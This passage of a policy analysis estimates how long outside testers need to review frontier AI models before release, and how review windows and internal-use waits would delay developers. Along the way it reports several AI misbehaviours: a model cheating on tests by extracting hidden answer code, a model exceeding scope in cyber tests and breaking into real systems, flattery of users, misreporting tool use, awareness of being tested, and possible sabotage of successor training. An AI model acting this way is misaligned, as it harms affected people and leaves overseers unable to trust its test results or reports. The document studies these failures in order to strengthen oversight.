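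The GPT-4o update would have required notice under paragraph 3 because it involved further training. The monitor would then have had five working days to read the expert testers' comments. The cumulative test alone might have missed the update, since OpenAI had no test for flattery. The monitor should therefore be able to add a test to the schedule when a new kind of problem appears, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

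If the change at xAI was an accident, nobody would have sent a notice. The hourly comparison would still have caught the old instructions, as long as the fingerprints included the code that brought them back. A daily comparison might have been too slow, because the episode lasted only 16 hours.

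## What outside testers can finish before a release

The model clause gives the monitor 10 days before a developer first uses a model internally and 30 days before public release. Whether those periods are reasonable depends on how long outside tests take, and there is little public data on that.

### How long testers have had

Besides METR, the main outside testers are two government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behavior. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US Commerce Department. Developers describe some of the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

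In the table, "missing" means that no figure is available, not that the tester had no time.

| Model | Tester | Days of access | Final version? | What the tester examined | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, June 2026) | METR | Missing | Yes, plus a "railfree" version | Long software tasks; OpenAI's answers to a risk questionnaire | A capability score that did not depend on how METR treated cheating |
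| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | UK AISI | Missing | Missing | Alignment, and how easily others can monitor the model | Missing |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | UK AISI | Missing (43 test runs) | Missing | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Cyber safeguards, which were off |
| Unreleased Anthropic models (2026) | METR | 79, for records and interviews | METR did not use the models | Benchmark scores, internal training metrics and staff accounts of faster research | Direct tests |
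| Models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | CAISI | Missing | Missing | Security risks | Missing |

The only firm number in the table comes from a study in which the tester never used the models, so it can't show how long a pre-release test takes.

The gap is widest for CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 deals, so all five companies now take part voluntarily. But the federal testing framework is secret, and the 30-day maximum in the June order may differ greatly from the usual length of a test.

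The GPT-5.6 Sol case shows more clearly what a tester needs. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software. With two versions, a tester can simultaneously measure what a model can do and what users will get. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's summary before publication.

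OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September and includes sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Those tests must have finished by then, though the card does not give their starting dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a release to a limited set of organizations first and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Such a short first stage gives outside testers little chance to catch anything they missed.

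### Which work goes faster with more people

Automated benchmarks are the easiest tests to speed up. A tester with 500 two-hour tasks needs 100 hours to run them ten at a time, but only 10 hours to run them 100 at a time.

Reading the results can take longer than producing them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The final score depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so more computing power would not have settled what the score meant. Suppose a tester has 2,000 runs and software flags 10% of them as suspicious. Reading those 200 runs at half an hour each takes 100 hours, or about three days for four people.

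Testers can also miss a problem if they do too few runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. At that rate, a tester would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong in five runs, and about a 10% chance in ten.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model do something harmful, is harder to speed up. Ten experts can try more attacks than two, but each has to learn how the model responds, and the best attack in the second week often builds on a partial success from the first. It is also hard to hire ten people who understand both biology and AI models within a day of receiving notice.

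Testers can't shorten a long-running agent task by running more copies of the agent. If an agent needs four days to finish a job, ten copies will produce ten results, but still after four days. This problem is growing as models take on longer work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

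Outside testers can't test safeguards until the developer has built them. They can prepare attacks earlier, but attacks that beat last month's filter may fail against the new one. If testers find a fault, they have to wait for the developer to fix it before they can retest. Adding an instruction might take the developer an afternoon, while more training could take weeks.

A schedule with invented numbers shows how this adds up.

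| Work | Days needed | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the tester's tools | 3 | Day 0 |
| Automated benchmarks | 3 | Day 3 |
| Checks of safeguards | 5 | Day 3 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 | Day 3 |
| Long-running agent tasks | 12 | Day 3 |
| Repair | 10 | Day 15 |
| Retesting | 5 | Day 25 |
| Writing the conclusion | 3 | Day 30 |

The tasks add up to 51 days, but running the four kinds of test at the same time shortens the review to 33. Doubling the number of red-teamers would then save no time, because the agent tasks would still finish last. Without a repair, the review would take 18 days.

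### Starting with an early checkpoint

Testers can save time by starting before the model is finished. With an early checkpoint, they can connect their tools, remove broken tasks and learn how the model tends to behave. In the schedule above, this would save at least the first three days and probably part of the red-teaming time.

Early tests provide better evidence that a released model will have a dangerous capability than that it will lack one. If an early checkpoint can break into a well-defended test network, the released model probably can too. If the checkpoint fails, that is much weaker evidence that the released model will fail, because the developer may be about to train it for another month.

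Results about behavior go out of date faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, showed that a few changes in training can alter how a model treats people without making it a new product. Later training may also fix a fault, so finding one in an early checkpoint doesn't prove that the released model has it. Results about safeguards stop applying when the developer changes the filters or the instructions, even if the weights stay the same. A new tool can also let the model do more than earlier capability tests measured.

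Once the developer freezes the final version, the tester should repeat some of the earlier tests on it. Suppose an early checkpoint solved 40% of 400 tasks, and the tester reruns a random sample of 100, of which the checkpoint had solved 40. If the final version solves 43, the difference could easily be chance, and the old results are probably still usable. If it solves 60, the model has changed, and the tester should rerun all 400. For dangerous abilities and safeguards, it's safer to repeat the most important tests in full whatever the sample shows.

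### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Some outside reviewers work mainly from a developer's own evidence. This is quicker than testing the model, but the reviewer can't learn much that the developer hasn't already looked for.

A good example is METR's review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training.

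Jurkovic and colleagues could not confidently rule out misalignment from the evidence in the report. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they say it did neither and that their conclusions did not change.

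A reviewer with only a document can still find flaws in its argument. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, from February, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and it thought the evidence was too weak to support the report's conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. A reviewer working before release could not have used that evidence.

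METR later had much closer access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, it saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Another month with the same records might not have narrowed that range much, because much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

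This access changed what METR could say about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

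Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on the tests. A longer window gives testers more time to use existing methods, but they would still lack settled methods for these questions.

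### Replaying old conversations

Having better evidence ready on the first day can shorten a review. OpenAI has been working on a method called Deployment Simulation, which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

To forecast how often a new model will behave badly, OpenAI takes real conversations with an older model, removes the older model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Software then counts how often the new answers contain bad behavior, such as lying about using a tool. After release, OpenAI can check the forecast by making the same count on the new model's real conversations.

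OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studies about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers registered their forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behavior in advance. They made the forecasts for other models after the fact, so those are somewhat weaker evidence.

Across the models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurred ten times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. According to The Decoder, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common. For behaviors whose rates changed a lot, it did better than OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

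The method would also have exposed a new fault before release. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI's automated audit of the simulated conversations found the behavior only in a later study, after the model was released.

The replayed conversations also look real to the models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly all traditional tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models' awareness of being tested among the limits of its assessment.

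Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. To predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 and had a second model imitate the tools. When that second model had enough information about the original files and tools, the simulated sessions were almost impossible to tell from real ones. The same approach could inform a review before internal deployment.

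But the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a popular chatbot handled 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 500 times a day. The method also replays messages people sent to the old model, and they may ask a more capable one for different things. OpenAI presents it as an addition to red-teaming, not a substitute.

Outside testers also lack access to OpenAI's private conversations. When the researchers instead used 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. WildChat is good enough for spotting a large change, but probably not for settling an argument about a small one.

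A monitor could ask for the simulation results with the notice, along with the forecasts for the previous model and the rates observed after its release. If those forecasts were accurate, the monitor could spend less time on common faults and more on rare, severe ones. Any estimate of the days saved would be a guess, because OpenAI has published results on accuracy but not on the length of reviews.

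### Evaluators who are already inside

Having testers inside the company before the notice arrives also saves time. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis.

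Before the developer has a version to submit, embedded evaluators can follow training, connect their tools and argue about which tests matter. The CMA did similar work with Google before the cookie standstill. Embedded evaluators can also look at records that a developer would not think to include in a notice.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company, wanting to disclose incidents quickly, first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems. It found three. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others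 as serious. The first search missed the fourth incident because it didn't cover the right transcripts, a mistake that an outsider with good access may be able to spot.

Six people have about 126 working days between them in a month. If a 30-day release review takes four of them full time, it uses 84 of those days and leaves 42 for training, internal use and incidents. Two such reviews in the same month would need 168 days, more than the six have.

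Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat embedded evaluators as monitors. A consent order could address the lack of authority by making access compulsory, and it could require evaluators to disclose close relationships and stay out of cases where they have one. Finding enough qualified people would still be difficult.

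### Testing in turn

Two testers can work on the same model at once, but the US government has reportedly asked to test new models before the UK institute does. The reviews would then happen one after the other.

If two institutes each need 20 days, testing takes 20 days in parallel or 40 days in turn. In a 30-day window, testing in turn would leave the second institute only ten days. Any delay in the first test would reduce that time further, unless the developer agreed to wait longer.

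The one advantage of testing in turn is that the second institute could examine a version the developer had repaired after the first test. But the developer can provide most of this benefit by giving both institutes the model on the same day and the repaired version later. If the US concern is secrecy, the US could keep its classified tests to itself while the UK institute runs the others. An order for a single company should set one date when every tester's access begins, so that a dispute between governments doesn't shorten anyone's review.

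### What 14, 30, 60 and 90 days could cover

The middle column below is a judgment that assumes a complete notice, a frozen version, and testers with enough staff and computers. The evidence in the last column is mostly indirect.

| Window | What testers could plausibly finish | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Automated benchmarks, a first check of safeguards and a reading of the developer's own results | METR published a review of a revised Anthropic report nine days after receiving it, but had already reviewed an earlier version |
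| 30 days | Also about two weeks of red-teaming, agent tasks lasting several days and perhaps a small repair | The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| 60 days | Also one substantial repair and a full retest | No case with a known number of days |
| 90 days | Also a second repair, or a study of why the model misbehaved | METR's 79 days of access at Anthropic still left a wide range of estimates |

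The nine-day figure comes from METR (2026), which reviewed two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews on 12 March. METR took longer on a larger project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window lasted four weeks, and METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the window closed.

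Understanding a fault can also take much longer than finding one. UK AISI published its report on Mythos 5 on 4 August, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's behavior followed 80 days later. Some of that time may have gone to other work, but a 30-day review is unlikely to produce a full explanation.

Extending the window from 14 days to 30 probably adds the most useful testing per day, because testers then have time to attack the model as well as score it. A second month is useful mainly when the first month finds something to repair. This supports a 30-day window, extended only for a specific fault or an unfinished test, instead of 60 days for every model. Fourteen days might be enough for a modest update if the testers have already worked with an early checkpoint and can repeat the important tests on the version people will use.

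## Calculating the delay for a frontier AI developer

A 30-day review window can delay a release by less than 30 days, because developers normally leave some time between finishing a model and launching it, and a reviewer can work during that time. The delay also depends on how often the developer launches new models and how many reviews one team must handle.

### How often new models come out

The calendar below covers major releases by OpenAI and Anthropic since April 2026. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview that month, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The June date comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and the early September date comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *The Epoch Brief*, from the research group Epoch AI, dates Claude Fable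 5.2 to 9 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (not for the general public) |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (general release) and Mythos 5 (selected partners) |
| June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Summer | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (a limited group first, paying customers within days) |
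| September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

Google's dates are harder to establish. Its model in the June comparisons was Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OODA Loop. By early December, its best public model was Gemini 4.

The intervals depend on what counts as a release. Anthropic took 153 days to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, but it launched two Opus models in between, so it released an important model about every seven weeks on average. The Opus models can't be left out as minor, since *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. OpenAI took only about ten weeks to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. With a 60-day window, either company could easily have a second model ready for review before the first review ended.

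### Subtracting the time already planned

Call the length of the review window W, and call the time the developer had already planned between the freeze date and the release S. Then:

added delay = the larger of 0 and W − S

If the developer planned to launch 14 days after freezing the model, a 30-day window delays the launch by 16 days, a 60-day window by 46 and a 90-day window by 76. Developers don't usually publish their freeze dates, so the 14 days are an assumption, and the result is quite sensitive to it.

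| Review window | S = 0 days | S = 14 days | S = 30 days | S = 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 30 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days | 60 | 46 | 30 | 15 |
| 90 days | 90 | 76 | 60 | 45 |

A developer that runs its own long tests on the frozen model therefore loses less time to the review than one that ships the week after training ends. This is a good feature of the rule, because careful testing adds less to the total delay. The benefit depends on the outside review running alongside the developer's own tests. If the reviewer has to wait until those tests are finished, S is effectively zero.

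The formula also assumes that the developer sends a complete notice on the freeze date. If the notice takes another week, the window starts a week later, and the added delay in the 60-day case rises from 46 days to 53.

Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, not on April's Mythos Preview, so the gap of about two months between the preview and Fable 5 is not an example of a long S. Testers could have learned a lot from the preview, but they would still have needed to test the June version.

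### When the review finds a fault

A fault takes time to repair and retest. In the hypothetical schedule for outside tests, the developer finishes the repair on day 25 and the review ends on day 33. The review fits within a 60-day window but overruns a 30-day one by three days.

Whether a repair restarts the window affects the delay more than those three days do. If the repaired model counts as a new version and the window starts again on day 25, the developer has to wait almost another month, even under the shortest window in the table.

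| Review window | No fault | Fault, with the same window continuing | Fault, with a new window after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 days | 19 days | 41 days |
| 60 days | 46 days | 46 days | 71 days |
| 90 days | 76 days | 76 days | 101 days |

A 30-day window that restarts after every fix can delay a faulty model almost as long as a 60-day window that doesn't restart. Restarting the window also gives the developer a reason to argue that a fault doesn't need fixing. For a narrow fix, extending the window by the length of the retest makes more sense.

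This time shouldn't count as added delay if the developer would have found the fault itself and postponed the launch anyway. If the developer would have launched the faulty model, the review did cause the delay, but the public got a repaired model.

### Why the delays usually don't add up

Suppose a developer plans a new flagship every 90 days and a 60-day window adds 46 days to each. The schedule normally slips by 46 days in total, not by another 46 with each release (184 days after four), because the engineers train the next model while the reviewers test the current one. Each model is still ready for review on its original date and comes out 46 days late, so releases remain 90 days apart.

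This is no longer true if the next model has to wait for the previous one to come out. A developer might need customer feedback before it can continue, or the engineers who would train the next model might be busy answering the reviewers' questions. If each delay pushes back the next model by the full amount, the lost days add up. If only a quarter of each delay carries over to the next model, the total delay soon levels off.

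| Release | Days late if work continues in parallel | Days late if a quarter of the delay carries over | Days late if all of it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Second | 46 | 58 | 92 |
| Third | 46 | 60 | 138 |
| Fourth | 46 | 61 | 184 |

If a single release adds a delay of D, and a share f of each delay carries over to the next release, the lateness approaches D / (1 − f). With D at 46 days, the limit is about 61 days if f is one quarter and 92 days if f is one half.

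Although the release calendar shifts only once, the delay affects customers in every cycle. For 46 of every 90 days, they use a model that the developer would otherwise have replaced.

### One team, six reviews

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer is free whenever a notice arrives. If one team reviews one model at a time and each review takes 60 days, six reviews take 360 days, almost the entire year. A seventh would end 55 days into the next year.

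The delay from a queue grows with each release, unlike the 46-day shift. With eight evenly spaced releases a year, a notice arrives about every 46 days, but each review takes 60 days, so each model waits about 14 days longer than the one before. The eighth would wait about 100 days for its review to begin.

Releases are not evenly spaced either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out within about a week of each other. If one team had received their notices a week apart, the second model would have waited 53 days for the first review to finish and another 60 for its own. After subtracting the 14 days already planned, its added delay would have been 99 days instead of 46.

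If reviews arrive at random and each takes 60 days, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins as 60 × u / (2 × (1 − u)) days, where u is the share of the year the team is busy.

| Reviews a year | Share of the year the team is busy | Average wait with evenly spaced notices | Average wait with notices at random times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | None | 29 days |
| 4 | 66% | None | 58 days |
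| 5 | 82% | None | 138 days |
| 6 | 99% | None | Years, in the long run |

A team that should be able to handle six reviews can therefore handle perhaps three in practice, unless someone schedules them. A monitor at one company can schedule reviews, because the monitor knows the company's plans months ahead and can ask it to move a freeze date by two weeks. An agency that oversees a whole industry can't easily tell competitors when to finish their models, so it needs spare staff for months like November.

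At 60 days each, reviews of the eight entries in the release calendar would have taken one team 480 days. The entries fell within about 244 days, from April to November, so the reviews would have occupied nearly two teams with no slack. This count covers two companies and excludes Google and any updates.

A team can reduce the load by overlapping reviews, since testers spend part of a 60-day window waiting for long agent tasks to finish or for the developer to make repairs. If each review needs only 25 days of a team's time, one team can in principle complete 14 a year. A drafter should estimate the window and the staff time separately, because adding staff shortens the queue but may not shorten the tests.

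### Waiting before internal use

Delaying a public release mostly postpones sales, but delaying internal deployment can slow research, because developers use each model to help build the next. The schedule may then fall further behind with each model, rather than moving back once by a fixed amount.

Amodei's November essay proposes a wait of this kind, in a passage that *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes in full. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Amodei presents the idea as a legal principle for the industry, not as a penalty for one company.

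The proposal restricts only one use of the model. As worded, it would let the developer sell the model on the first day, use it for safety research or have it answer the finance department's emails. Anna Wang's stricter proposal bars all internal use except safety testing. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in *How to pace the US frontier* and suggested that only models trained at least nine months earlier should be used to help with AI research.

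Anthropic has started with a shorter delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at improving future models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Nobody outside the company can enforce the delay. Amodei called it an experiment and said it may get longer.

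A small example with invented numbers shows why even a 60-day wait may slow research only a little. Suppose researchers without AI would need 180 days to develop the next model. They work 1.5 times as fast with the old model's help and twice as fast with the new model's.

- Without a wait, they finish in 90 days (180 / 2).
- With a 60-day wait, they do 90 days' worth of work in the first 60 days with the old model. The other 90 take 45 days with the new one, for a total of 105.

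The 60-day wait has cost 15 days, because the researchers didn't stop. As long as the wait ends before the next model is finished, the cost is:

extra days = wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

A 14-day wait would delay research by three and a half days. The delay recurs with every generation because each new model has to wait. After five generations, 60-day waits would have delayed research by 75 days in total. Each delay is also longer if new models improve by larger steps. If the new model doubled the researchers' speed compared with the old one, each 60-day wait would delay research by 30 days.

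Stopping training as well might not add much lasting delay. Anna Wang, whose proposal lets training continue during the wait, argues that the developer could catch up quickly after a stop because it would have a stock of better methods it hadn't yet used.

### The estimate of 126 days

Gould and Bostock estimated the effect with a much more detailed model, the latest "takeoff model" from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It simulates how fast AI research might speed up as AI takes over more of it. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

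They give the same reason as in the small example, that research continues with the best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the newest. The total delay can still exceed a single wait because there are many models between now and superintelligence.

In September Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form would not provide that much time. They find that a 60-day wait produces about 2.1 days of delay per day waited, compared with about 2.6 for a 14-day wait, so the delay per day seems to shrink somewhat as waits get longer. Even at a rate of 2.1, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days.

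Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used his group's modeling to look at two earlier milestones.

| Wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not estimated |

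The first two columns come from Lifland, and the last comes from Gould and Bostock. Lifland gives a single figure of about two months for the whole range from 60 to 90 days at the first milestone, and 3.5 to 5 months at the second. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on the same group's modeling.

Lifland acknowledges that his figures are medians of very wide distributions. He also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only a model with significantly greater capabilities, so the delay could be shorter than Lifland estimates unless the rule also counted small improvements together.

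It is also uncertain how much AI speeds up research. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that AI's share falls below half after accounting for this. If Tadepalli is right, taking away the newest model for 60 days would slow researchers less than METR's figure suggests.

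There are also good reasons to think the headline number leaves out some of the wait's benefits. It covers only the date of superintelligence, not what testers can do in the meantime. If a new model would sabotage its successor's training, 60 days of testing might reveal this before the model had the chance. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. This control matters most later, if capable new models start to arrive every few weeks. Patel points out that when progress is faster, the same number of days between two models means a larger difference in ability. In the formula above, the old speed would be a smaller fraction of the new one, so the same wait would slow research more.

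So the 126 days are best read as a rough estimate from one family of models, but they make it hard to believe that a 60-day wait alone would cause a delay of years.

### Limiting computing power instead

Other proposals would slow research that makes models more capable by limiting the computing power companies may spend on it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping this research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Companies would shift the rest of their computing power to customers, safety research and other work.

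Tadepalli's article helps explain why this has a larger effect. In its formula, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. In an example disclosure from the cap's supporters, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% with the same labor would slow its progress to about 52% of the old rate ((15/64)^0.45). The fall might be larger, since AI workers also need computing power. A wait that reduced effective labor by a fifth would leave progress at 88% of the old rate (0.8^0.55).

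elifland and romeo compared the two approaches directly on 24 November, in a post that Lifland cites as his group's own work. They rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better than deployment lags, but say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately. A lag has advantages over the longer term, and they would ideally combine the two. If one turned out to be much more feasible politically, they would support that one.

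The wording of the two approaches is hard to compare because a cap has no trigger. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the version of the proposal on its own website, want companies to log every computing job, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish the totals perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, but they think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

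An error of six percentage points would be large compared with a 15% cap. A wait is easier to check because the auditor mainly needs to know which model the staff are using and when it became available to them. The cap's great advantage is that a company can't avoid it by renaming a model or dividing an improvement into small steps. A wait seems better for a monitor at one company because it is tied to an event the monitor already reviews, while a cap would require a second system of continuous accounting.

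### Delays that have already happened

Developers have voluntarily delayed several models this year. None of these delays came from a fixed outside review window, so they can't confirm the calculations, but they show what holds up a release in practice.

| Case | What the developer delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Release, to add safety testing | Not published |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Permanent for this version; a successor came out in mid-November |
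| Anthropic's next generation | Start of the main training run | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release | Open-ended |

Axios reported that OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra after determining that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks could reach the company's "critical" threshold. OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal on 28 September. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called that decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behavior.

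The arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra is an uncertain measure of the GPT-6.1 delay. If GPT-6.1 was originally due sometime in October, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship. But OpenAI might have planned GPT-6.2 for November anyway, in which case customers missed one version and GPT-6.2 arrived when planned. The case does suggest that repair time can matter more than the window in the formula for added delay, since choosing 30 days or 60 would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra fit to release.

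Anthropic has moved the start of its next pretraining run, the longest and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Constantin reports that no incident caused the delay, and that the company wants the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress is too slow, according to Constantin. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

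In Lifland's modeling, however, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than the one planned for November. In the same modeling, the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Both judgments can be right, because a competitor may gain six weeks in the market even if the long-term pace of research hardly changes.

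Anthropic's other measure is a pause in the general release of new frontier models. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. It lasts until the company's filters against misuse improve, and it has already delayed some launches. Combined with a research wait of only 14 days, the pause could let the company's internal models become much more capable than those the public can use. A monitor who wanted to prevent this would have to set the two waits together.

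### What the delay costs, and who pays

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day. A 46-day delay then initially costs the developer $230 million. If the whole release calendar shifts by 46 days, the company's revenue stays about 46 days behind where it would have been, but each later model doesn't add a separate loss of the same size. If the company is growing fast, the 46-day gap costs more every year.

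A delay also keeps users from the benefits of the newer model. OpenAI reports that in one simulated test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A business that ran 1,000 such tasks during a 46-day delay would need about 583 more hours of total task time with the older model. The loss could be more serious in medicine. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its own protein design experts speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Early access for selected partners can preserve much of that benefit during a review, if the order allows it.

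Delay has some benefits beyond the testing itself. Security staff had from April to June to prepare for models like Mythos before the public could use one. AI Futures Notes says the best protection against catastrophic misuse, at least for a few years, might be to hold back public models enough to leave defenders well ahead of attackers. But the post mostly warns against delaying public release, and it adds that this strategy would take discipline.

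The greatest harm from delay probably comes from competition, and it depends on which other developers also have to wait. Assuming again that Anthropic had planned 14 days between freezing Fable 5.2 and launching it, a 30-day window that applied only to Anthropic would have moved the launch from 9 to 25 November, about a week after GPT-6.2 Astra. A 60-day window would have moved it to 25 December, nearly six weeks after Astra. If both companies had faced the same window, and each had a review team available, both would have launched later but in the same order.

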